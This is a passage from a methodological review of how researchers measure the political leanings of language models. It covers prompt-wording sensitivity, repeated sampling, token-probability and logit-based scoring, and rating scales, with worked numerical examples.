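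Both conditions forced a choice, because the free-text prompts also asked for a clear stance for or against. The conditions differed in whether the model chose from a list of options or produced a piece of writing. The reversals therefore don't show the effect of forcing a model to choose, although people often cite them as evidence against doing so.

All 42 reversals went from agreement to disagreement. A change of political outlook would be unlikely to produce this pattern, since the quiz mixes left-wing and right-wing statements. Either a habit of agreeing with statements in a multiple-choice list or a habit of disputing them in an opinion piece would produce it. The researchers also report that free text made both models more right-leaning and more libertarian. Their percentages work out to small counts. On economic statements, four of GPT-3.5's six reversals and seven of Mistral's ten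 were to the right. On social statements, 11 of GPT-3.5's 13 reversals and 9 of Mistral's 13 were in the libertarian direction. The political direction of these changes also depended on which statements each model had agreed with at first, so a model that had mostly agreed with left-wing economic statements could mostly move right.

None of these experiments measures preference strength, because Röttger and colleagues recorded only one answer per prompt, at a temperature of zero. When replacing "thoughts" with "view" reverses GPT-3.5's answer, its probability of agreeing may have fallen from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%. The complaints that forced choice hides strength and that its results are unstable therefore need separate evidence and different remedies. A graded measure taken with a single prompt would distinguish 51% from 95%, but its result could still change completely under the next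 prompt.

### How a score can repeat and still move

Other researchers have found that compass scores are very stable. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political quizzes to 26 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and repeated each quiz ten times. Differences between models accounted for 90% of the variance in the compass's economic scores and 96% in its social scores, so little of the variance came from differences between runs of the same model. DeepSeek V3 had an economic score of −4.12 in all ten runs.

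The researchers conclude that political alignment is a persistent characteristic of a model and not a passing effect of prompting or chance. Their ten runs support only the claim about chance, because every run of a given quiz used the same prompt and so cannot show how the model would answer under a different one. Each prompt required a strict answer format and stated that the test was not about the model's personal beliefs.

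*Navigating the digital spectrum* separates the two sources of variation with a standard identity. If $C$ is the score and $s$ the prompt, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first term is the average variation between runs of the same prompt, and the second is the variation between the average scores of different prompts. Repeating one prompt does not measure the second term.

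An invented example with one proposition shows how the two can swap positions. "Agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, and the researcher uses two wordings equally often.

| Probability of agreeing under each wording | Temperature | Variance between runs | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 | 0.2499 | 0.0001 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

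In the top row, a researcher who uses only one wording gets the same answer 95% of the time and would naturally call the model consistent. Someone who uses only the other wording gets the opposite answer just as often. The two lower rows describe a nearly undecided model. At a temperature of 1, its answers vary from run to run and the wording has little effect on them. At a temperature of 0, the wording alone determines the answer, which is the same on every run. The total variance is 0.25 in all three rows.

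The Gemma and Qwen models behaved somewhat like this. For the four largest, total variation stayed roughly level as the researchers changed the temperature, but at low temperatures more of it came from the prompt and less from random draws. The shift was pronounced in the Qwen models and slight in the Gemma models. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which makes wording look as influential as possible wherever a model is almost evenly divided. The 23 contradictions they found in GPT-3.5 are real, but some may come from propositions on which the model barely leaned either way.

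The same reasoning helps to reconcile their results with Rozado's. When each model took each test ten times, its scores on a test typically varied by only 6.7% of their mean. Rozado drew a new combination from 18 openings and 28 endings for every item, whereas Röttger and colleagues used one opening question for a whole quiz. If some wordings push every answer slightly to the left and others push it equally far to the right, using a single wording for 62 equally weighted items adds up to 62 pushes in one direction. With a wording drawn separately for each item, most of the pushes cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{62}$, or eight. Rozado's scores could therefore vary little between runs even if individual answers depended on the wording.

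### Do different tests agree?

Rozado's main defence against the charge that the choice of test was arbitrary was to use 11 tests. Most of them placed the chat models left of centre. The clearest exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrist, and the Political Spectrum Quiz showed no significant lean on its authoritarian-libertarian axis. This agreement makes it unlikely that the left-wing result comes from one website's peculiar propositions. The format could still have affected the results, because all the tests offered fixed options and Rozado presented them in the same way.

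*PoliticsBench* (2026), which used multi-stage role-play, also found that most models lean liberal. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of the eight models averaged between 19 and 39. Grok averaged slightly on the conservative side of zero, but its scores varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. However, models sided with centrist parties on Barmettler's Swiss referenda, so a lean on general principles may not carry over to concrete votes.

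It is also easier to establish agreement that models are "left" than that they are "libertarian". Sakhawat and colleagues tested 26 models, and all but one landed in the compass's left-libertarian quadrant. They also used SapplyValues, a quiz that scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. Across the models, the compass's social score had almost no correlation with the authority score (0.05) but a clear negative correlation with the progressivism score (−0.64). The researchers conclude that for language models the compass's social axis mainly captures cultural traditionalism, not support for a powerful state.

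The published averages show that a perfectly repeatable score can still be mislabelled. SapplyValues placed 21 of the 26 models on the authoritarian side of zero, though mostly by less than two points. GPT-5 scored −6.07 on the compass's social axis, which is firmly libertarian, but +1.67 on the authority axis of SapplyValues. The two quizzes' economic axes agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.55, but they still disagreed about Grok 4, which scored slightly left on the compass and right of centre on SapplyValues.

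Some researchers know about these problems and still use the compass. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven models answer it as 200,000 invented characters and collected more than 260 million responses. They argue that free text would have been impractical at that scale, and they cite Rozado's finding that different tests agree as a reason to trust the direction of the results. Their choice is also easier to defend because they were measuring how far a character description moves a model from its usual position, and subtracting one measurement from the other removes any error that affects both equally.

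### Neutral training that moves the score

That defence requires the error to stay the same, which is harder to ensure when researchers alter the model itself. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, examined this with four small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on a smaller collection of text, with eight different datasets. For each of four tasks (classification, conversation, question answering and summarising), one dataset contained political material and a matching one did not.

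The researchers then gave the compass to the original and fine-tuned models, using the ten opening questions from Röttger and colleagues' study and eight combinations of text-generation settings, including temperature. This produced 2,693 completed tests. The settings made almost no difference to the original models' scores. The wording of the prompt clearly affected their economic scores, but not all their social scores. In an analysis that included the fine-tuned versions, wording significantly affected scores on both axes for all four models.

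Fine-tuning changed the scores too, and whether the text was political seemed not to matter. For each type of text, Kamal and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the originals 32 times, across four models, four tasks and two axes. Scores shifted significantly in 26 comparisons for neutral text and 24 for political text. The results were similar on 8 Values, another popular quiz. The researchers remark that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they take the change in the models' scores as a reason to doubt that such tests measure political bias.

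Another explanation is that any further training changes how a model responds to a questionnaire, for example how readily it agrees, so its scores would move without a change in its political leaning. The counts also don't show whether political text caused larger shifts than neutral text, because a significant shift can be small. Even so, the result weakens studies that compare scores before and after training. Feng and colleagues moved RoBERTa's social score by six points by training it on text from left-leaning forums. To attribute such a change to the politics of the text, a researcher has to train a second copy of the model on neutral text and show that its score moves less or in another direction.

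### Keeping only the answers that hold

Researchers can discard unstable answers instead of averaging over many wordings. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, proposed interpreting only the statements on which a model gives the same verdict throughout a series of tests. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and wrote three paraphrases of each, a negation, and a version that reversed the meaning without using "not". They also used six instructions and swapped the order of the two permitted answers.

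Each model answered every prompt 30 times. An answer counted as statistically clear only if the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive replies excluded both 0.45 and 0.55, which takes about 22 of the 30 replies on the same side. A statement passed if the model also kept its position across the paraphrases and the swapped answers, and reversed it for the negation and the opposite.

Larger models did better, with Llama 2 70B giving clear answers to more than 80% of the statements and Mistral 7B to about 40%. For comparison, six students answered a sample of 50 statements with their variants. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the students scored 0.90 across paraphrases and Llama 2 70B scored 0.89. A consistent respondent should switch sides when a statement is negated and score −1, but the students scored −0.69 and Llama 2 70B scored −0.36. A model may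 fail this test because it misinterprets "not", so failing doesn't prove that it has no settled answer to the original statement.

On the statements that passed, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, although Ceron and colleagues consider this lean reliable only for the two largest, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. Both favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, but they also favoured law and order, which is more typical of the right, and took no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues therefore report reliable preferences on particular policies, which they call political biases, but not a political worldview, which would have to be consistent across policies. A single point on a compass cannot show whether a model has such a worldview or only a set of separate biases.

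The filter makes the direction of a model's answers more trustworthy, but it has drawbacks. It keeps a different set of statements for each model, so two models' scores may be based on different questions. A score near zero on an issue can mean that a model's answers were balanced or that too few of them passed the filter, so Ceron and colleagues mark the issues with fewer than six reliable statements. The filter also removes the statements on which a model is ambivalent or indifferent. It doesn't measure the strength of the remaining preferences, because it treats a model that agrees 75% of the time like one that always agrees.

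### Models of 2025 and 2026

The high rate of unusable answers is the finding most likely to be out of date. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, had current models write about political issues and found refusals in only 0.9% of 146,350 texts. This doesn't establish that unusable answers have become rarer, because the study didn't ask for the models' own opinions, and even the models of 2024 seldom refused outright but instead gave disclaimers and discussed the issue. In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, whose newest models date from August 2025, all 26 models completed the compass, but the prompt allowed only a coded answer, so the audit can't show how many would pick a side without that restriction.

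Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models are less affected by rewording, but not immune to it. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when researchers rephrased the request, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did. The overall ideological pattern held under every phrasing. A model from the GPT-3.5 family had contradicted itself on 23 compass propositions, but parliamentary motions may be easier to answer consistently than one-line maxims about society.

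*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists other factors that researchers have found to change a model's measured position, including answer format, the order of the labels, the user's identity and the model's version. When Barmettler put the same political questions to models in different languages, the share of consistent answers ranged from 50% to 98%, depending on the model. Language also moved the compass scores of the Gemma and Qwen models, often by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

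The larger Gemma and Qwen models still leaned left-libertarian after these changes, and a few extreme answers didn't account for the lean. For the largest Gemma model, the most probable answer pointed left on 71% of the economic propositions and in the libertarian direction on 70% of the social ones, where a respondent who answered without regard to content would score 50%. The smallest Gemma model, whose answers didn't depend on the questions, scored 50% on both, so its place near the centre of the map doesn't indicate moderate views.

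When the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their social scores varied a little over half as much between prompts as they did without it. Their average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left, so the models were not simply expressing the same position more consistently. Reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes, because the two modes also used different temperatures and length limits.

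## Reading preference from answer probabilities

Repeating a question 100 times is a slow way to estimate how often a model would give each answer. With many models, researchers can instead read the probability of every possible next token from a single run. However, the next token is not always the model's answer.

### From token probabilities to a score

Each permitted answer needs its own token. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" start with the same word, so the first token can't separate them, and researchers usually label each option with a number or a letter instead. They then run the model once on the prompt and read the probability of each label as the next token. Several tokens may stand for the same label. Llama 3.1, for example, has seven tokens for "A" that differ in spacing or capitalization. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026)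 adds up the probabilities of all such variants.

Suppose a model responds to a political proposition with these probabilities:

| Answer | Value | Probability | Rescaled over valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Disagree | −1 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Agree | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Strongly agree | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Other words | none | 0.30 | left out |

The valid answers have a total probability of 0.70. Dividing each probability $p_k$ by that total gives rescaled probabilities $q_k$ that add up to 1. If $v_k$ is the value of answer $k$, the expected score is the average value, weighted by these probabilities:

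$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \bar v = \sum_k v_k q_k = \frac{-0.10 - 0.30 + 0.33 + 0.04}{0.70} \approx -0.04$$

The log-odds compare the two sides and ignore the grades:

$$L = \ln\frac{0.33 + 0.02}{0.30 + 0.05} = 0$$

The most likely answer is "agree", so a questionnaire would record that answer at a temperature of zero. But the agreeing and disagreeing sides each have a total probability of 0.35, and the expected score falls slightly on the disagreeing side because strong disagreement is more likely than strong agreement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* used this method for the Political Compass Test. It rescaled the probabilities over the four answers to each proposition and used the results in the test's weighted sum. This gives a model's expected position on the map, and the variance around it, without sampling any answers.

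The variance matters because very different distributions can have the same mean. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for ratings from 0 to 5, and it works the same way here:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k (v_k - \bar v)^2 q_k \approx 1.30$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.14. A model that answered only "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", with equal probability, would also have an expected score near zero, but its standard deviation would be 2. Neither model has a moderate position halfway between the sides.

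These figures also depend on temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the agreeing side's share from 50% to 54% and moves the expected score from −0.04 to +0.07, so the sign changes even though the model and the question are the same. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, acknowledge this dependence and set the temperature to 1 throughout.

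### The probability on other words

Rescaling discards the 0.30 probability on other words. A second model that put a tenth as much probability as the first on each valid answer, and 0.93 on other words, would have the same rescaled probabilities, log-odds and expected score, but it would rarely begin its reply with one of the four answers.

The first model's score of −0.04 describes only the replies that start with a valid label, and the discarded replies could also change the result. The model would agree 65% of the time if all of them went on to agree, and 35% if all went on to disagree. Its expected score would be 0.57 if they all ended in "strongly agree" and −0.63 if they all ended in "strongly disagree".

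The 0.30 on other words can mean different things. If most of it is on "I" or "As", the model may be about to explain that it has no opinions, and researchers should count that separately. The probability may also be on formatting symbols that precede an answer, in which case the model is still answering the question. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two permitted letters, and they mention that some models tend to put symbols such as an asterisk before a label. Researchers can tell these cases apart by looking at the most likely invalid tokens and continuing the text from each.

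Some certainty scores hide how little probability a model gives to the valid answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* measures how certain a model's vote is by dividing the larger of the probabilities for "for" and "against" by their sum. A model with 0.001 on "for" and 0.00001 on "against" would count as 99% certain, although it would almost never begin its answer with either word. A reader therefore needs the total probability on valid answers as well as the certainty score.

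### Estimating the same figures from samples

When a company doesn't reveal a model's answer probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling answers at a temperature of 1 and counting how often each one appears. The 2026 study *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* uses the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5 where they are available and ten samples where they are not.

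Ten samples give only a rough estimate. With $n$ independent draws, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an evenly divided model, the standard error of the share of draws that agree is 0.16 with ten draws, 0.09 with 30 and 0.07 with 50. Such a model will therefore quite often agree in seven of ten draws. In the worked example, 30 draws would produce about 21 valid answers, and the expected score would have a standard error of about 0.25, roughly six times the score.

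Sampling is least reliable when a model leans strongly toward one answer. If a model disagrees with probability 0.01, about 90% of ten-draw samples contain no disagreement, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Distinguishing a probability of 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of draws, even though the log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. Buchanan and Foster, who asked commercial models each question between 20 and 50 times, point out that draws near an even split carry the most information about the underlying values.

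Samples have an important advantage over first-token probabilities because they can include the complete reply. If the model starts with "Sure, here is my answer", a researcher can wait for the answer and count it. Reading the first token's probability is more precise, but that precision is of little use if the model goes on to give a different answer from the one the token suggests.

### When the first token and the written answer differ

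The main objection to the method in 2024 was that the option a model's first-token probabilities favor might not match the one it chooses in its written reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys to six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. They recorded the option whose letter had the highest first-token probability, then let the model write its reply. A trained classifier, 99% accurate in tests, identified the option chosen in the text. They repeated each question with the options in ten different orders.

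The two readings disagreed on as many as 66.2% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and on 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest model refused 51.4% of the time, but the letters could still be ranked by their first-token probabilities. The readings also disagreed when the model did answer. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in five of the six but did not eliminate it.

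Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" 97% of the time, with "A" 0.2% of the time, and with "B" 0.1% of the time. Rescaling the two letter probabilities to sum to 100% gives 67% for A and 33% for B, which looks like a clear preference for A. But these figures describe only three replies in a thousand, and the model might usually choose B in the others.

The first token can also depend on the prompt's layout. When Wang and colleagues added a sample question whose answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token probabilities favoured C in about 85% of cases, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

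On questions with correct answers, every model's written answers were at least slightly more accurate than its first-token answers. The smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0% right in writing and 34.9% by first token, so its first-token answers were not a better measure of what it knew. Written answers to the opinion questions also changed less when the options were reordered, except with Mixtral. For the models that often refused, some of this stability may come from repeated refusals, because the researchers counted refusals as answers.

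The comparison covered only the top option, so it doesn't show how wrong the full distributions were. A mismatch matters less when two options are nearly tied than when one has a first-token probability of 95% and the written answer is the other. The models are also old, and the larger ones did much better. Still, the experiment showed that a graded measure based on these probabilities needs to be checked against written answers before anyone interprets its exact values.

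### Eight ways to get a survey answer

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Survey Response Generation*. They gave models descriptions of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answer. The tests covered votes in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, plus seven American questions on social change, each with five ordered answers. Ten open models, two of which reason before answering, produced 32 million simulated responses.

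Three of the eight methods used token probabilities. One read the probabilities for the first token, another limited the vocabulary to valid options, and the third read the probabilities after the fixed words "My answer is". Three more had the model fill in a rigid template, giving either an option, reasoning followed by an option, or a stated percentage for every option. In the remaining two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text, either as one option or as percentages.

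Choosing an option in the template predicted individuals' answers better than the first-token method did. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every answer option equal weight, was 0.15 higher for the American election and 0.24 and 0.22 higher for the German ones. On the questions with ordered answers, the gain was only 0.015 and not statistically clear. Those questions are the most similar to a political questionnaire, so the large gains in predicting votes may not apply to such questionnaires.

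Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether a method gave the same answer when they reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.53 with a limited vocabulary and 0.74 with the template. Free writing followed by classification scored 0.76. Adding "My answer is" raised the first-token score only to 0.32, so reading the probability after this phrase did not remove the method's sensitivity to labels and order.

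The researchers advise against token-probability methods for simulating surveys. That advice does not fully apply to measuring a model's own leaning, because they judged methods by how well the model imitated other people. The first-token method was also not always worse, since it matched how groups of Americans voted in 2016 better than free writing with a single classified answer did. The agreement scores are more relevant here, because a measure of a model's politics should not depend on whether "agree" is option A or option D.

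Another remedy is to score the full text of each answer. The probability of "strongly agree" is the probability of "strongly" multiplied by the probability of "agree" after it. Longer answers tend to be less probable because their scores are products of more numbers below 1, so researchers average the log-probabilities per token. Some phrases are also common whatever the question, so a researcher can subtract the score the same phrase gets after a neutral cue with no question.

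The choice of correction can change a study's result. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained copies of a small model on web pages that individual people had visited, then compared the copies' answers to a knowledge quiz with those people's answers. The personal training raised agreement by 5 percentage points when scores were corrected only for length, but the gain disappeared when they were also corrected for common phrases. Studies that score answer texts therefore need to report results for more than one version of the score.

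### Uses in political research

Haller and colleagues tried to make the next token a genuine answer by showing the model many examples. They took the Smartvote answers of 192 politicians who won seats in the Swiss parliament in 2023. Their method, questionnaire modelling, gives a model 60 questions with one politician's answers and asks for that politician's answer to another statement, such as one saying that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures. They did this for seven statements and averaged over the politicians. If $a_i$ is 1 when politician $i$ really said yes and 0 otherwise, the bias is

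$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes}) + p_i(\text{no})} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i$$

About 30% of the politicians agreed that a child does best when one parent stays at home full-time. The text-prediction version of Llama 3.1 70B had a bias of +21 points on this statement, so its average probability of "yes" was about 51%. The chat version had a bias of −26.5 points, so its average probability of "yes" was about 3%. The researchers needed examples in the prompt to make this comparison, because without them "yes" and "no" were usually missing from the text-prediction version's ten most likely tokens.

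The examples also reduced the effect of wording. Across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the bias of Llama 3.1 405B typically varied by 11.5 points, compared with 30.1 when the model saw no examples. For GPT-3.5, the variation fell only from 25.2 to 21.7. With the smaller models, random answers to the 60 questions worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that the examples mainly taught the answer format.

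Real and random examples nevertheless produced different biases, sometimes in opposite directions. The last example had a particularly strong influence. Questionnaire modelling therefore measures how a model's predictions of Swiss politicians' answers differ from their actual answers. A model with no bias in this sense could still take sides when a user asks for its own view. A large bias also may not be political. One version of OLMo, another open model, answered no to everything, so it appeared strongly biased against all seven statements.

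*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* uses probabilities to locate the effect of wording inside a model. The researchers gave four Gemma and Qwen models the 239 policy statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected, with a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". They added four kinds of rewriting that kept the meaning, such as changing active sentences to passive, to the existing negations and opposites. They drew 30 answers to each prompt and tested for a clear leaning in a similar way.

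The smaller Gemma model had a clear leaning on nearly every statement, and the larger one had a clear leaning on slightly more than half. The larger model's answers varied little when repeated, so where it had no clear leaning, it was probably answering consistently near the midpoint rather than switching randomly between sides. A test without a neutral option would have forced those answers to one side. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning typically moved the smaller model's answers by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale, whereas repeating the same prompt moved them by 0.2 to 0.4.

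For the second experiment, the researchers rescaled the token probabilities over the seven digits and measured how much probability had to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving 0.20 of the probability from 5 to 6 counts as 0.20, and moving it from 2 to 6 counts as 0.80. They then copied the model's internal activity from the original statement into a run on the rewritten one. Copying activity from the middle and later layers brought the distribution closest to that of the original statement. An agree-or-disagree record would have shown only the cases in which the answer crossed the midpoint.

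### Logit gaps as economic preferences

Buchanan and Foster make a bolder claim for the numbers. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds at a temperature of 1. They treat that difference as a measure of utility, because drawing a token is mathematically the same as choosing from a random utility model:

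$$U_i = u_i + \tau\varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of option $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise drawn from a particular distribution. The model picks the option with the highest total. Economists who study people have to infer $u_i$ from choices, but they can read it directly from an open model.

The equivalence is exact for any set of logits, including those of a model that always picks the first option. It cannot by itself show that the logits express a preference, so Buchanan and Foster tested that separately. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, with a prompt ending in "I choose Option". To remove any attraction to a label, they also swapped the portfolios. If $g$ is the log-odds of A over B, and $g'$ the same quantity after the swap, the corrected gap is

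$$\Delta = \frac{g - g'}{2}$$

Suppose $g$ is 1.4 and $g'$ is −0.2. The preference for the portfolio originally labelled A is then 0.8, and the bias toward the label A is 0.6. A political researcher could use the same correction after swapping "agree" and "disagree", provided the label's effect stays constant.

The models did very well on the direction of preference. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the tested sets of three portfolios had a consistent ranking. The models did worse on the strength of preference, which the researchers tested by adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two and so should not have affected the choice between them. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on an index where 1 means no change in the log-odds. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, enough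 to turn an even split into 94 to 6. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' order of preference is fairly stable but its strength is not.

Their estimates also give a reason not to compare log-odds between models, since the same log-odds can correspond to a small advantage in one model and a very large one in another. An advantage of one percentage point in expected return added 1.48 to the log-odds in Gemma 4 31B but only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from a tie, Gemma would then choose the better portfolio about 81% of the time, and Llama about 51%.

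Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by comparing trade-offs. They measured each model's aversion to risk by dividing the effect of risk on the log-odds by the effect of return, which cancels out the model's overall scale. All twelve models were averse to risk, by amounts that differed nearly fourfold. The Political Compass Test has no common quantity like return to divide by, so its log-odds can't be used as simply to compare strength of preference across models.

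The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion and tested whether the method could recover it. For a target of 0.0045, the estimate on new portfolios was 0.00456. This shows that the estimation works when the logits follow such a preference. But the training and the test used the same kind of question, so the result doesn't show whether the model would act on its new preference elsewhere.

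### Right direction, wrong strength

Political questions have no correct probability to compare a model's with, but word order has a rough one. English speakers write "men and women" more often than "women and men", and a large collection of texts shows by how much. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on 75 such pairs in each of eight languages. They computed the probability of the whole phrase in both orders, after four different introductions, and compared the models' split between the two orders with the split in web texts.

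Averaged over the languages, the models favoured the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases. Their probabilities differed from the frequencies in the texts by 0.19 to 0.24 on average. An error of 0.2 is large for a measure of degree, since it could make a 70:30 preference look like a tie or like 90:10. The closest matches were in Chinese, where the texts often used one order almost exclusively, so a model could match the frequencies by being nearly certain of the more common order.

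The texts are an imperfect standard because they also reflect topic and genre, and imitating usage is a different task from judging a policy. But the study does distinguish identifying which option a model favours from measuring how strongly it favours it, which people easily confuse. A token probability can be a decent guide to the choice even when it is a poor guide to the strength of the preference.

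Yang and colleagues found better information about strength inside one of the models, Qwen3 4B. Its internal activity predicted how one-sided a pair was in the texts, with a correlation of up to 0.58. Altering that activity also changed the model's ordering probabilities. The model's output may therefore express only part of its internal information about strength.

### Hidden probabilities, reasoning and near-certainty

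Researchers can read complete probabilities only from models they run themselves or from services that disclose them. Ahnert and colleagues and *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* both describe OpenAI's service as returning only the 20 most likely tokens. Buchanan and Foster report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's services gave them no probabilities, while Google's gave them the first token's.

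A list of only the most likely tokens may leave out one of the answers. If "disagree" is missing, its probability is unknown but can't exceed that of the last token on the list. Treating it as zero makes the log-odds infinite, while using the last token's probability gives a lower limit for how far the model leans towards "agree". The service that Haller and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 405B returned only the probability of the token in the reply, so they forced the model to answer "yes" in one run and "no" in another, and read the probability of each.

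Models that reason before answering pose a harder problem. Their first token begins the reasoning, so Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after it. By then, the model may have written that it agrees, which makes "agree" almost certain. If $r$ is a piece of reasoning, the probability that a user will see agreement is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

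$$P(\text{agree}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{agree} \mid r)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning ends in agreement six times in ten, and its final answer matches the reasoning with probability 0.99. A single run will put the probability of agreement at either 0.99 or 0.01, although the model agrees about 60% of the time. The researcher has to sample the reasoning repeatedly, which removes most of the speed advantage. If the model skips the reasoning, one run is enough again, but it measures how the model responds without deliberation. Buchanan and Foster accept this limit and describe what they measure as the preference a model has before it reasons.

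Finally, training can push the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they add little information to the chosen answer. In Haller and colleagues' tests, the average probability of "yes" was close to 50% for both versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but the standard deviation was 9 points for the text-prediction version and 41 for the chat version. A standard deviation of 50 would mean that every answer was completely certain. Some of the extra spread is useful, because the chat version also predicted the politicians more accurately (84% against 55%).

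A high choice probability doesn't by itself establish a strong preference, as the constant-error model shows. The study of parliamentary votes nevertheless treats high probabilities as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitments. It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always put nearly all the rescaled probability on one vote.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) avoids token probabilities partly for this reason. It cites evidence that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion, and asks models to state percentages instead. This concentration is a clear fault when the model is supposed to represent a population, but not necessarily when the subject is the model itself, since one person can be certain about a question that divides a country.

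## Asking models for a rating instead of a yes or no

A researcher can also ask the model to rate how much it agrees, using a number or phrase from an ordered scale. This works when a company hides its models' answer probabilities. It also works when a model reasons before it answers, because the rating comes after the reasoning.

A stated rating and a choice probability measure different things. A model might write "6 out of 10" in 99 of 100 runs, which is a mild rating given very consistently. As with answer probabilities, an average rating can hide a split between opposite ends of the scale, so researchers still have to repeat the question and report the spread.

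### Scales from five points to 21

Likert scales remain common in political research. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models copy the ideological slant of a question, used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and recoded the items so that a higher score always indicated the same political direction. The scores make conditions easy to compare, but the paper warns of acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, so it also collected free-text responses.

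*Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) used 12 to 38 Likert questions on each of 20 topics. It found that prominent models lean toward "progressive-collectivism", and that newer models do so more strongly and consistently.

Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Bias in the Mirror*, kept the propositions of the Political Compass Test but replaced its four options with a scale from −10 to 10. The scale includes zero so that models could stay neutral and small changes of opinion would show. They asked each question 20 times. Depending on the model and language, the standard deviation of the answers ranged from 0 to 2.64 points, and rephrasing the question changed the answers by 0.09 to 2.19 points on average.

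Rennard and colleagues then had two copies of a model argue for opposite sides of a proposition and asked a third copy for its rating before and after reading the debate. The average change ranged from 0.28 to 8.82 points. A drop from 8 to 3 is a considerable change, but the model would give the same answer both times on an agree-or-disagree test.

Even a long scale may not distinguish between models if they all score near one end. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) placed models' positions on climate change on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus. When the systems had no information about the user, they all averaged at least 9.6, and GPT averaged 10.00. A researcher could not tell from these scores whether one model holds the consensus view more firmly than another.

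### Why the steps may not be equal

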